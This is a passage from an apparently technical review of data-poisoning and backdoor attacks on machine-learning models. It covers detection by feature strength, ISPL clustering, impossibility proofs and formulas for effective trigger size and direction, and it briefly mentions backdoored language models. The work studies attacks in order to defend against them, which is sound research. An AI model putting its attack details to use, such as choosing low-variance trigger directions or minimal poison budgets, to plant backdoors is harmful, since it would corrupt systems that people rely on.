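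The one-parameter model shows why that condition matters. Adding k copies of an example with input 1 and label 0 changes the slope by −2k ÷ (100 + k).

| Copies added | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.4 | −0.32 | −0.33 |
| 100 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The second-order term improves the estimate for 20 copies, but for 100 copies it cancels the predicted effect entirely. With 100 copies, the terms of the expansion no longer shrink, so adding more of them doesn't improve the estimate.

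A first-order estimate can also be too low when poison is added to clean data. If a backdoor works only once the training set contains about 100 poisoned examples, the derivative at zero poisoned examples is close to zero. The estimate for 250 examples multiplies that derivative by 250 and could still predict almost no effect.

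## Using feature strength to find poisoned examples

A defender who has only a dataset doesn't know which images are poisoned or what the trigger looks like. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore search for the group of images that forms the strongest feature and delete the images the search selects most often. This works only if the trigger is the strongest feature. They justify this assumption partly by arguing that every detection method has to assume something.

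### Why detection needs an assumption

In classical statistics, researchers can find corrupted data points because they know roughly how clean data is distributed, such as in a bell curve. Nobody has such a description of photographs, so Khaddaj and colleagues argue that it is impossible to distinguish a trigger, such as the hats they pasted onto cat pictures, from a natural feature, such as a tennis ball, using the data alone. They also cite earlier work in which adding deer antlers to other CIFAR-10 pictures made models more likely to classify them as deer. A detector that flagged every pattern with this effect would also flag antlers, which models need in order to recognise deer.

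Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a formal version of this argument. Their detector has the training set and the exact distribution of clean data, and must decide whether some of the examples came from a different distribution. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and backdoor. If the number of possible examples is finite, the training set must grow roughly as the square root of that number for detection to work.

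A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean images are spread evenly over all possible images, and the attacker draws poisoned images from a secret tenth of them. No single poisoned image looks unusual, so the only clue is that images repeat too often. Repeats become likely only when the number of samples approaches the square root of the number of possible images. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, that square root has about 3,700 digits. But the theorem covers the worst possible data, so a detector can still work on real photographs if its assumptions fit them.

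*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows that detecting a backdoor in a finished model can be possible if the trigger is chosen at random. In the paper's game, an attacker alters a function so that it gives a different answer on a trigger input and on few others. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which. If the attacker can choose the original function after seeing the trigger, the two cases can look identical. If the attacker must fix the original function before the trigger is randomly chosen, a defender with unlimited computing power can succeed, provided that the alteration affects few enough inputs relative to the complexity of the function class. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender exists for general programs. People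 who poison data usually choose their own triggers, so defenders of datasets need other assumptions.

Khaddaj and colleagues identify four in existing defences:

| What the defence relies on | Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The network's internal representations | Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups | The attacker designs poison that mixes with the clean examples |
| The form of the trigger | The trigger is small, or has some other known property | The trigger is a natural object such as a hat |
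| Effects on accuracy | Training on poisoned examples does not help on clean ones | Clean-label poison also teaches the model about its class |
| Common features in the clean data | Features with more examples than the attacker controls are enough for good accuracy | Accuracy depends on rare features |

The last assumption underlies certified defences that train separate models on separate parts of the data.

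### The strongest-feature assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is stronger, by at least some gap δ, than every other feature with the same number of supporting examples, p. They compare strengths at k = qp, the typical number of poisoned examples in a random subset containing a fraction q of the data. With 750 poisoned images and subsets of half the data, k is 375.

By their reasoning, an effective backdoor must be strong at some k, but it may not be strong at the k being sampled. In experiment 2, strength was almost zero when measured on random halves of the data.

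They also argue that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's pattern first. But natural features can't always replace the attacker's trigger. Antlers, for example, make models answer "deer", which doesn't help an attacker who wants "dog". An attacker may also accept a backdoor that works half the time, and its trigger could be weaker than some natural feature.

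The assumption is much harder to satisfy if every yes-or-no function counts as a feature. A dataset of 50,000 images contains about 10^1,689 sets of 750, and the trigger's support has to be stronger than all the others, including near-copies of itself. Suppose each red-square image raises the margins of the others equally and affects nothing else. Replacing one of the 750 with a clean image then gives a set with about 99.7% of the trigger's strength, so δ can be at most about 0.3% of that strength. Restricting features to a class of valid ones could rule out such near-copies, but the search covers every set.

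### Searching for images that support one another

The search calculates a feature's strength from the matrix of datamodel weights, as the average weight among the feature's own images minus the average weight of other images on them. The strongest feature is therefore the one whose images raise one another's margins the most, compared with how much other images raise them.

Take six images, A to F. A, B and C have a red square, and each has a weight of 0.6 on the other two. D and E are similar photographs of a plane, with weights of 0.5 on each other. All other weights are zero. Four of the 20 possible sets of three have these strengths:

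| Set | Strength |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.60 |
| D, E, F | 0.17 |
| A, D, E | 0.03 |
| A, B, D | 0.01 |

Checking 10^1,689 sets is impossible, although checking all 20 was easy. Finding the best set exactly is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. This follows from the case where every weight is 1 or 0 and every image has the same number of 1s. In that case, finding the best set includes the problem of finding a clique (a group in which every pair is linked), which is a standard NP-hard problem. Khaddaj and colleagues report that a commercial optimiser needed several days for each instance of a reformulated version. The problem may be far easier on poisoned data than in the worst case, because the poison raises a whole block of weights at once.

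They settle for an approximate search:

1. Start with a random set of k images.
2. Consider every exchange of one member for one non-member, and make the exchange that increases the strength the most.
3. Stop when no exchange increases it.
4. Repeat from 1,000 random starts for each of ten values of k, from 10 to 5,120, because a defender doesn't know how many images are poisoned.

In the small case, a search that starts at A, B, D moves to A, B, C. One that starts at A, D, E moves to D, E, F and stops because no single exchange improves that set. Half of the 20 possible starts end at D, E, F, so the method needs many starts.

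Each image then receives 1/k points for every solution of size k that includes it. The points for each size total 1,000, but an image in every solution of size 10 gets 100 points, while one in every solution of size 640 gets only about 1.6. A few nearly identical clean photographs could therefore rank above most of the poisoned images. The researchers delete the 10% of images with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

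### What the guarantee requires

Khaddaj and colleagues prove in their Lemma 2 that an exact search would return the poisoned images and no others if

δ > 2 × p × C × √e × n^(1/4).

Here n is the size of the training set, e is the datamodel's mean squared error, and C is the constant from the error bound for strength estimates. For n = 50,000 and p = 750, the gap δ has to be about 22,430C times the datamodel's typical error, √e.

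The condition is stricter than necessary because the proof adds up strengths over all 750 images, while the assumption is about their average. For an average gap, the factor p cancels and the requirement falls to about 30C times the typical error. The paper doesn't specify C, but following the steps of the proof with these sizes gives about 0.8.

Even the weaker condition is too strict to meet. A backdoor that raises the margin by 10 over 749 images has an average strength of about 0.013. If near-copies limit the gap to 0.3% of that strength, the datamodel's typical error would have to be one or two millionths. Even a gap as large as the trigger's entire strength would require an error below about 0.0006. The lemma also doesn't apply to the approximate search or the scoring, so it cannot explain why the method works in practice.

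Averaging is a more likely explanation. A set of 750 images has more than 560,000 weights between its members. If the errors in those weights were independent, their average would have an error about 750 times smaller than that of a single weight. A block of slightly raised weights could then stand out even though no single weight is reliable. The proof, however, has to allow for the case where all the errors are in the same direction.

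### Eight experiments on CIFAR-10

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image ranks above a random clean one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. For the "poison known" column, they calculated the trigger's strength at every image using the true list of poisoned images. The last column shows the results of the search, which does not use that list. In experiments 5 and 6, the attacker also distorted the images before adding the trigger.

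| Experiment | Attack | Poison share | AUROC, poison known | AUROC, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dirty-label | 1.5% | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| 2 | Dirty-label | 5% | 60.9%, then 99.3% | 92.3% |
| 3 | Dirty-label | 1.5% | 98.0% | 74.4% |
| 4 | Dirty-label | 5% | 97.7% | 80.2% |
| 5 | Clean-label, distorted | 1.5% | 99.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | Clean-label, distorted | 5% | 99.9% | 93.2% |
| 7 | Clean-label, undistorted | 5% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
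| 8 | Clean-label, undistorted | 10% | 98.3% | 95.5% |

In experiment 2, the researchers got 60.9% with random halves of the data and 99.3% after switching to smaller subsets. They also deleted 20% of the images instead of 10%, because this experiment had more poison. A defender would not have known to make either change.

Khaddaj and colleagues take the high scores in the "poison known" column as evidence for the strongest-feature assumption. These scores show that poisoned images respond to the trigger more than clean images do, but they don't measure whether the trigger is stronger than other features. The search scores in experiments 3 and 4 may be much lower because the search got stuck, or because it found natural groups of images that support one another more strongly than the poisoned images do.

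The deletions still disabled every backdoor. In experiment 1, accuracy on triggered images rose from 19.9% to 85.1%, and the share that models assigned to the attacker's class fell from 87.9% to 0.8%. Even in experiment 3, which had the worst ranking, accuracy on triggered images rose from 49.6% to 84.1%. In all eight experiments, accuracy on triggered images ended within one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images.

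A defender can stop a backdoor without finding every poisoned image, as long as too few remain for it to work. In experiment 8, the training set had 5,000 poisoned images, and the researchers deleted 5,000 images. Some poison must have remained because the ranking was imperfect, but models then gave the attacker's label to only 3.4% of triggered images. The defense also removes clean data, which made up at least 4,250 of the 5,000 images deleted in experiment 1. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 points across the experiments.

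### A cheaper rival

Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, assume that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones, or vice versa. They prove that if this holds for every part of the data, the set that a model learns best when trained on a random portion of it is either all clean or all poisoned. Their algorithm, inverse self-paced learning (ISPL), looks for such sets. It briefly trains a model on a random quarter of the current set, keeps the examples the model fits best, and repeats with a smaller set. On CIFAR-10, it divides the data into eight groups this way, and does so three times. Models trained on the separate groups then vote on every example's label, and ISPL drops most of the examples whose labels lose the vote.

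Khaddaj and colleagues compared ISPL with their own method and with spectral signatures, which looks for outliers in a network's internal representations. The table shows accuracy on triggered images.

| Experiment | No defence | Feature strength | ISPL | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9% | 85.1% | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| 2 | 12.9% | 83.1% | 85.8% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 49.6% | 84.1% | 85.6% | 78.2% |
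| 4 | 10.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 83.7% | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| 6 | 41.9% | 84.8% | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| 7 | 71.7% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| 8 | 52.1% | 84.7% | 71.3% | 71.9% |

ISPL did 1 to 3 points better in the first six experiments. It also kept accuracy on clean images 1 to 2.5 points higher in all eight. Feature strength did slightly better in experiment 7 and much better in experiment 8. The poisoned images in those two experiments were ordinary, correctly labelled pictures with a trigger added, so they probably helped models classify clean images, which violated ISPL's assumption.

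Jin and colleagues ran a wider range of tests, on CIFAR-10 and a collection of traffic sign images. ISPL reduced the attack's success rate to below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. ISPL succeeded in 50 of 55 scenarios when the attacker poisoned 5% of the affected class, but in only 36 of 55 at 20%. It also failed in half of the CIFAR-10 scenarios that used a small picture, such as a peace sign, as the trigger. In one failure, the attacker had poisoned 10,000 images across all ten classes, and ISPL missed 9,027 of them. ISPL worked in 20 of 24 scenarios against an attacker who chose which images to poison by studying how the algorithm behaved on clean data.

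ISPL needs far less computation than feature strength. Based on its published settings, all its training for CIFAR-10 adds up to fewer than 400 passes through the full dataset. Feature strength needs 100,000 models, each trained for 24 passes over half the data. That equals 1.2 million full passes, at least 3,000 times as many, and a defender who has to try several subset sizes must repeat the training for each one.

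Getting weights from gradient-based influence estimates would take less compute, but these estimates do poorly at finding poisoned examples. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) reports that influence-based methods did poorly at retrieving the poisoned images responsible for a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 test with 1% poison. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a similar failure in a language model fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned, while a method based on the model's internal representations found the poison with nearly 100% precision. However, both tests started from inputs that had already set off the backdoor, and a defender screening a dataset before training has no such inputs.

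### Tests on harder datasets

Good results on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence that a defence will work on larger datasets. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, compared with about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes. Only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and about 5% reported running times.

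The reviewers then ran about 3,000 experiments on 15 defences. On ImageNet-1K, most of the defences either left the backdoor working or reduced ordinary accuracy to almost nothing. Only Meta-Sift scaled well, keeping accuracy at roughly 66% to 80% and the attack's success rate at 1% or less.

ISPL did badly in these tests. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 training images, a simple patch trigger still worked 93.8% of the time after ISPL had processed the data, and some runs did not finish within ten hours. The amount of poison partly explains these results. Poisoning 5% of CIFAR-100 adds 2,500 false examples to a class with 500 real ones, and ISPL always keeps the half of each class that its models fit best, which in this case could be mostly poison. Abad, Krček and colleagues also used every defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably understates how well several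 of the defences can work. They did not test feature strength, which would require training thousands of models on each large dataset.

All eight of Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments used poisoned data, so the evidence also doesn't show how the method performs on clean datasets. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all defences are evaluated only on backdoored models, and that false alarms on clean models go unreported. Every dataset has some strongest feature, so a rule that deletes the top 10% of images will delete them even if nobody has tampered with the data.

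Benchmark results can be misleading. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that BackdoorBench, a public leaderboard, lists identical results at poison shares of 0.1% and 1% for three attacks, which suggests a data-entry error. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) found that detectors with good benchmark scores often missed backdoors planted with unusual training settings.

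### Other patterns that activate the same backdoor

Some defences repair a model after training, and researchers usually judge the repair by whether the original trigger still works. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can miss a remaining backdoor. On CIFAR-10, one repair method reduced the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%, close to the 10% expected by chance, but other patterns still produced the attacker's class 74% to 87% of the time. After a second repair method, the original trigger succeeded 7% to 10% of the time and the other patterns 63% to 85%.

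These patterns are less practical than an ordinary trigger because the researchers had to compute a new one for each image and model. Small computed changes can also fool unpoisoned models, so a high success rate alone doesn't prove that the backdoor survived. Abad, Franch and colleagues address this by choosing patterns that shift the model's internal representation in the same direction as the original trigger. Running the same search on a model trained only on clean data would show how much of the effect comes from the backdoor. The finding may also help defenders detect a backdoor without recovering its exact trigger.

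The result complicates the idea that each backdoor corresponds to one feature. The alternative patterns can produce behaviour that the model learned from the red squares, even though they appear in no training image. Because their support is empty, their feature strength can't be measured and no search of the training data can find them.

The trigger feature therefore identifies the examples that created the backdoor, but not every input that can activate it. Identifying those examples is enough for a defender who deletes them and retrains from scratch, provided that little poison remains. A defender who repairs an existing model also has to test it with patterns the attacker never used.

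## Exact results in simple linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Adding a trigger of a given size to an input always changes this total by the same amount. Researchers can therefore calculate a backdoor's effect with a formula instead of measuring it with thousands of training runs. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) derive such a formula and find that, beyond a certain point, a larger trigger in the training data weakens the attack.

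### The model

The data has two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. The inputs in each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in many dimensions. The two distributions have the same spread, but one is centred on μ and the other on −μ. The attacker takes a share ε of the training set, all from class −1, adds a trigger to each input and changes its label to +1. The trigger has a fixed direction v and a size t, so it changes an input x to x + tv. For a photograph, v could be a patch in one corner and t the strength of the patch.

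Training picks the weights θ that minimise the average loss plus a penalty on large weights. Two numbers then describe the result. The trigger response, v·θ, is the rise in the output per unit of trigger. The class response, μ·θ, is the average output on clean inputs from class +1. When somebody uses the trigger on an input from class −1, the average output is

(size of the test trigger) × (trigger response) − (class response),

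and the attack works if the output is positive. The attacker can choose any t for the training data but may have less freedom later, since a sticker on a stop sign can only be so large. Flynn and colleagues therefore vary t and hold the test trigger fixed.

Flynn and colleagues let the number of dimensions and the number of training examples grow together in a fixed ratio. Older analyses often assume far more examples than dimensions and so miss the effects of limited data. Flynn and colleagues also assume that the trigger direction is almost unrelated to the difference between the classes, which is plausible because two arbitrary directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) had studied the simpler case in which the data varies equally in every direction.

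### Why the trigger response peaks

If the loss is half the squared difference between the output and the label, the trigger response is

At ÷ (B + Ct²), with

A = εV(1 + 2(1 − ε)M), B = 1 + M and C = εV(1 + (1 − ε)M).

V measures how easily the classifier can put weight on the trigger direction, and M measures how easily it can learn the difference between the classes. Each is larger when the data varies less in the corresponding direction and when the penalty on large weights is smaller. M also grows with the distance between the classes.

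A version with a single weight w shows where this form comes from. Poisoned examples have the output tw and the label 1, and the clean data and the penalty together resist any weight on the trigger with a cost of cw²/2. Training minimises

ε(1 − tw)²/2 + cw²/2, which gives w = εt ÷ (c + εt²).

The numerator is the pull of the poisoned examples, which grows with t because a larger trigger makes each unit of weight change their output more. The constant in the denominator is the resistance to that pull. The t² term appears because the squared loss also penalises outputs above 1. When t is large, a small weight brings the output to 1, and a larger weight would increase the loss on these examples.

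With a poison share of 5% and M = V = 1, the constants are A = 0.145, B = 2 and C = 0.0975. These illustrative values do not come from a real dataset. The response peaks at t = √(B ÷ C), or about 4.5. The table also gives the class response, which comes from a similar formula in the paper, and the test trigger size that would fool the classifier half the time.

| Trigger size in training, t | Trigger response | Class response | Test trigger needed |
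|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.452 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 0.121 | 0.456 | 3.8 |
| 4.5 | 0.164 | 0.468 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.481 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 0.071 | 0.485 | 6.9 |

An attacker whose test trigger cannot exceed 3 succeeds more than half the time only if t is close to 4.5. Training with a trigger of 20 is slightly worse than training with a trigger of 1.

The classifier still learns the large trigger. At t = 20, the average output on poisoned examples is 20 × 0.071 − 0.485, or about 0.93, close to the label of 1. If the attacker could also use a trigger of 20 on test inputs, and outputs varied little around that average, the attack would nearly always work. Larger training triggers backfire only when the test trigger is smaller.

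Adding poison raises the trigger response much less when the trigger is large. Raising the poison share from 5% to 20% increases the response from 0.069 to 0.220 at t = 1, but at t = 20 it stays at 0.071. Feature strength would therefore be close to zero for the larger trigger, even though the classifier has learned that trigger. More poison also lowers the class response at every trigger size.

Flynn and colleagues prove that the peak also occurs with other convex losses, including the logistic loss, which most linear classifiers use. The logistic loss does not penalise high outputs, but it becomes nearly flat once an example is far onto the side of the decision boundary that matches its label. When the trigger is very large, a small weight on it is enough to move the poisoned examples that far, and they then hardly affect training.

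### Clean accuracy and the direction of the trigger

Clean accuracy rises with the trigger size t. If the trigger is small, a poisoned example is almost an ordinary member of class −1 with a false label, so fitting it pulls the classifier away from the real class difference. A large trigger lets the classifier fit the poisoned examples through the trigger direction and leave its other weights nearly unchanged. In the table, the class response rises towards 0.487, compared with 0.5 without poison.

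A lower class response can reduce accuracy when data is limited, because the weights contain random errors that do not shrink with the response, making it harder to distinguish from noise. With unlimited data, it would not reduce accuracy by itself, since shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged. The noise grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. Flynn and colleagues calculated that the noise accounted for about 20% of the variance in a classifier's output on two classes of CIFAR-10, while the trigger accounted for less than 1%.

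The most effective trigger direction is the one in which the data varies least. If clean inputs vary in a direction, putting weight on it adds noise to their outputs, so training discourages that weight. This effect is weak when clean inputs hardly vary in the direction, which lets the poison have more influence. Less variation means a larger V in the formula, and doubling V in the example raises the peak response from 0.164 to 0.232 and moves the peak from 4.5 to 3.2. The attacker therefore gets a stronger effect from a smaller change. Flynn and colleagues prove the result about direction only for the squared loss.

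Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, had reached a similar conclusion for a wider range of models, including generative ones. In their analysis, the best direction for a trigger is the one in which clean data becomes rare fastest. If the clean data does not vary in some direction, a trigger in that direction can be as small as the attacker likes. In Flynn and colleagues' model, the penalty on large weights would still limit the response to such a trigger.

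### Tests on photographs

Flynn and colleagues tested the theory on the airplane and automobile images in CIFAR-10, about 9,600 training images with 3,072 numbers each. They poisoned 5% of the training data with a two-by-two-pixel patch in one corner, varied the patch's magnitude from 0 to 1.5, and kept the test trigger's magnitude at 0.5. For logistic regression, the measured curves closely followed the theory both on artificial Gaussian data with the same averages and covariances as the photographs and on the photographs themselves, which are not Gaussian.

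They then trained ResNet-18, a deep network the theory does not cover, 25 times at each setting. Clean accuracy again rose with the size of the training trigger, and attack success peaked and then declined. In a separate test with 20 trigger directions, attacks worked best along the directions in which the images varied least. All three findings therefore held in this network, though the tests covered only two classes from one dataset. The experiments do not show that the findings have the same causes in ResNet-18 as in the linear classifiers. They measured the noise in the weights only for logistic regression, and varied the poison share only in the squared-loss model.

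### Datasets that resist poisoning

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, asked why some datasets are much more vulnerable than others to attacks meant to lower overall accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. They ran the strongest known attacks on linear support vector machines, adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the number of clean ones.

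They explain the differences with three quantities, all measured along the direction that the clean classifier uses to separate the classes. Separation is the distance between the class averages, spread is the standard deviation within the classes, and the allowed range is the distance between the most extreme inputs an attacker may submit. The table gives the highest error that any attack caused.

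| Dataset | Error without poison | Increase from poison, in points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ allowed range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census incomes) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam email) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
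| Enron, borderline emails removed | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Accuracy on clean data is a poor predictor of how well a classifier resists poisoning. The classifier for the filtered Enron emails was almost perfect before the attack but was damaged the most, while the one for census incomes was often wrong but changed little. The Enron result also limits how far one can generalize from the experiment that Papernot and colleagues describe, in which an attacker had to flip about 30% of the labels to do serious damage. That attacker could change only labels, while Suya and colleagues' attacker also designs the inputs.

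A bound on the best possible attack shows why the allowed range matters:

error after poisoning ≤ (clean classifier's loss) + (poison as a fraction of clean data) × (loss on an example as wrong as the range allows).

With the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, the loss on a poisoned point is at most 1 plus the allowed range. If the clean loss is 0.05 and the range is 5, then 3% poison can raise the error to at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 6 = 23%. If the range is 100, the bound exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee.

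For Gaussian data in one dimension, Suya and colleagues solve for the best attack exactly. If the allowed range is wide enough, the poison reverses the classifier, so an error of 2% becomes 98%. Well-separated classes make this harder because a reversed classifier then has a very high loss on the clean data.

Here, a small spread in the direction that separates the classes protects the model by making the correct answer clear. Flynn and colleagues found the opposite effect in the trigger's direction, where a small spread helps the attacker by allowing a backdoor.

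Removing extreme inputs from the Enron data raised the ratio of separation to allowed range from 0.01 to 0.11, but 3% poison still increased the error by about 26 points. Better input representations helped more. The researchers trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using the internal features of various neural networks. Classifiers were harder to poison when the network's features separated the two classes better, and the increase in error had a correlation of −0.98 with each ratio. This evidence is only correlational. For full neural networks, the researchers report only a preliminary test, in which the same factors tracked the differences between datasets.

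### Groups that are easier to target

Within one dataset, some groups are much easier to target than others. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* reports attacks that add poisoned examples to the training data of a linear support vector machine until it misclassifies at least half of a chosen group. In artificial data with two well-separated clusters, groups at the edge of a cluster were easy targets, while one in the middle took more than 800 poisoned examples. A linear classifier can't misclassify a central group without also misclassifying many of its neighbours, and those correctly labelled neighbours offset the poisoned examples.

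The census data showed similar differences. The researchers attacked 2,736 groups of people with low incomes, such as divorced craft and repair workers, that the clean classifier mostly got right. It took 281 poisoned examples to make the classifier predict high incomes for half of those workers, but 1,490 to do the same for people who had never married. Groups were often easier to attack if more people with the same attributes actually had high incomes. In the artificial data, a group's size was a poor predictor of how hard it was to attack. This fits badly with NIST's statement that the number of poisoned examples needed grows in proportion to the group's size.

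The best predictor of difficulty was how much worse the attacker's preferred model performs on the clean data. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, prove a lower bound that helps explain this. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the poison has to make up for the target model's disadvantage on the clean data. Leaving out the penalty on large weights,

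poisoned examples needed ≥ (extra clean loss of the target model) ÷ (largest loss difference on any one allowed example).

If the target model's loss on the clean data is 300 units higher than some rival's, and each poisoning example can offset at most 2 units of that gap, the attacker needs at least 150 examples. For one group in the census data, the researchers' attack used 1,866 examples and the lower bound was 1,667, so no attack could have reached that target with far fewer. For a digit classifier with about 5% error, the attack used 1,737 examples and the bound was 874. The bound applies to reproducing one particular model, so an attacker who would accept any model that misclassifies the group might need fewer examples.

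The group experiments used only linear classifiers, and *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* states that it is unclear how well the findings extend to more complex models.

### Changing which inputs a model uses

Some linear methods also choose which input variables to use. The lasso, which Ilyas and colleagues used to fit datamodels, does this by setting most weights to exactly zero. People often interpret the remaining variables as an explanation, for instance as the genes related to a disease, so an attacker may want to change the selection even if accuracy stays the same.

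Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked a detector for malicious PDF files that counts occurrences of 114 keywords. They trained it on 300 files and compared the keywords selected with and without poison. Their index of similarity is 1 when the two selections are identical and 0 when they overlap no more than expected by chance. For the top 30 keywords, the overlap expected by chance is about eight. With less than 5% poison, or about 15 files, the index for the lasso's selections fell almost to zero.

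At 20% poison, the lasso's classification error rose from 2% to about 20%. Ridge regression, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, was somewhat less affected in both respects. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge does better because it spreads weight over more keywords, so each training example has less effect on the ranking. They did not test deep networks, which usually have no explicit selection step.

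### Whether the attacker sees the data

The attacks on the PDF detector worked about as well when the attacker had only a separate sample of similar files. In other cases, seeing the actual training data makes a large difference, as Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) prove for the lasso in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*. Their data-oblivious attacker knows the exact distribution of the data but not the sample drawn from it, while the data-aware attacker sees the sample before choosing the poison.

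The lasso selects a variable only if the sum of its products with the residuals, taken over the training examples, exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100 and each poisoned example can add at most 1 to the sum for one variable. An irrelevant variable whose sum is 0 takes 101 poisoned examples to get selected. But if there are thousands of irrelevant variables, one of them may have a sum of 80 by chance, and 21 poisoned examples are enough to get it selected. A data-aware attacker can look for that variable, but a data-oblivious attacker has to guess, because every irrelevant variable is equally likely to be the vulnerable one and the limit on the size of each poisoned example prevents an attack on all of them at once.

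Deng and colleagues prove that for any number of poisoned examples, and any two success rates strictly between 0 and 1, there is a problem of this kind where a data-aware attacker reaches at least the higher rate and no data-oblivious attacker exceeds the lower. In experiments on two noisy sets of gene data, even attackers who saw half the training examples could not identify the most vulnerable variable. On MNIST, which is less noisy, attackers needed to see less of the data before it helped. This may also explain the PDF result. With only 114 keywords and clear differences between malicious and harmless files, a second sample probably has much the same weak points as the first.

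Keeping training data secret can therefore protect a model, but Blanc and Valiant (2024) show in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that a larger dataset can replace the secrecy. If an algorithm that trains on n examples withstands attackers who cannot see the data, the developer can collect a much larger pool and train the same algorithm on n examples drawn from it at random. The algorithm then does almost as well against attackers who can see the whole pool. Seeing the pool helps little because the attacker doesn't know which examples the developer will draw. The attacker can control the same share of the pool as of the original dataset, and so also has to place more examples.

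This is consistent with Deng and colleagues' result, which compares the two attackers on a dataset of the same size. Blanc and Valiant's theorem requires a pool that grows as the fourth power of n. For n = 1,000, that is on the order of a trillion examples, ignoring the other factors. The true requirement may be much smaller, but they prove that for some tasks a substantial increase is unavoidable. Their theorem applies to any learning algorithm, including a deep network, but no developer could collect a pool as large as it requires.

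## Limits that hold against any attacker

Feature strength is an average over random selections of training examples, and Flynn and colleagues' formula for linear classifiers describes one kind of attack, so neither limits what a cleverer attacker could do. Some worst-case results show how much poisoned data is enough to defeat every learning algorithm, and others show how much a particular algorithm is certain to withstand.

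### Malicious errors

Kearns and Li proved the classical limit in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). In their model, each training example has probability ε of coming from an attacker, who knows everything about the task and may supply any input with any label. No algorithm can then reliably keep its error rate below a if

ε ≥ a ÷ (1 + a).

Suppose a tenth of all emails are copies of one newsletter, and a spam filter must learn from examples whether users consider it spam. Among 1,000 clean training emails, about 100 are copies of the newsletter with the true label. The attacker adds 100 more copies with the opposite label. The training set then looks the same whichever label is true, so the filter can do no better than guessing, and a wrong guess misclassifies 10% of all emails. The poison share is 100 ÷ 1,100, or 9.1%, as the formula gives for a = 0.1. An attacker who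 can choose which examples to overwrite needs only half as many, since relabelling 50 of the 100 newsletters also leaves the two labels tied.

When the poison share is small, this limit still allows high overall accuracy. With 0.1% poison, it rules out only error rates below about 0.1%. But an attacker who targets a single input may succeed even if the overall error rises by only that much.

### Why the square root of the dataset can be enough

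Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, prove a much stronger result about single inputs. It holds under these conditions:

- The m training examples are independent draws from one distribution, all with correct labels.
- The learning algorithm is deterministic, so the same training set always gives the same model.
- Without an attack, the algorithm gets the target input wrong with some probability δ, because some draws of the training set are unlucky.
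- The attacker knows the target, the correct labels and the whole training set, and may replace examples with other correctly labelled ones.

For any γ above zero, some attack then makes the algorithm get the target wrong with probability at least 1 − γ while replacing at most

√( m × ln(1 ÷ (δγ)) )

examples. The table shows this budget for an attacker who wants to raise the probability of a mistake from 1% to 99%.

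| Training examples, m | Replacements that are enough | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 303 | 3.0% |
| 1 million | 3,035 | 0.30% |
| 1 billion | about 96,000 | 0.0096% |

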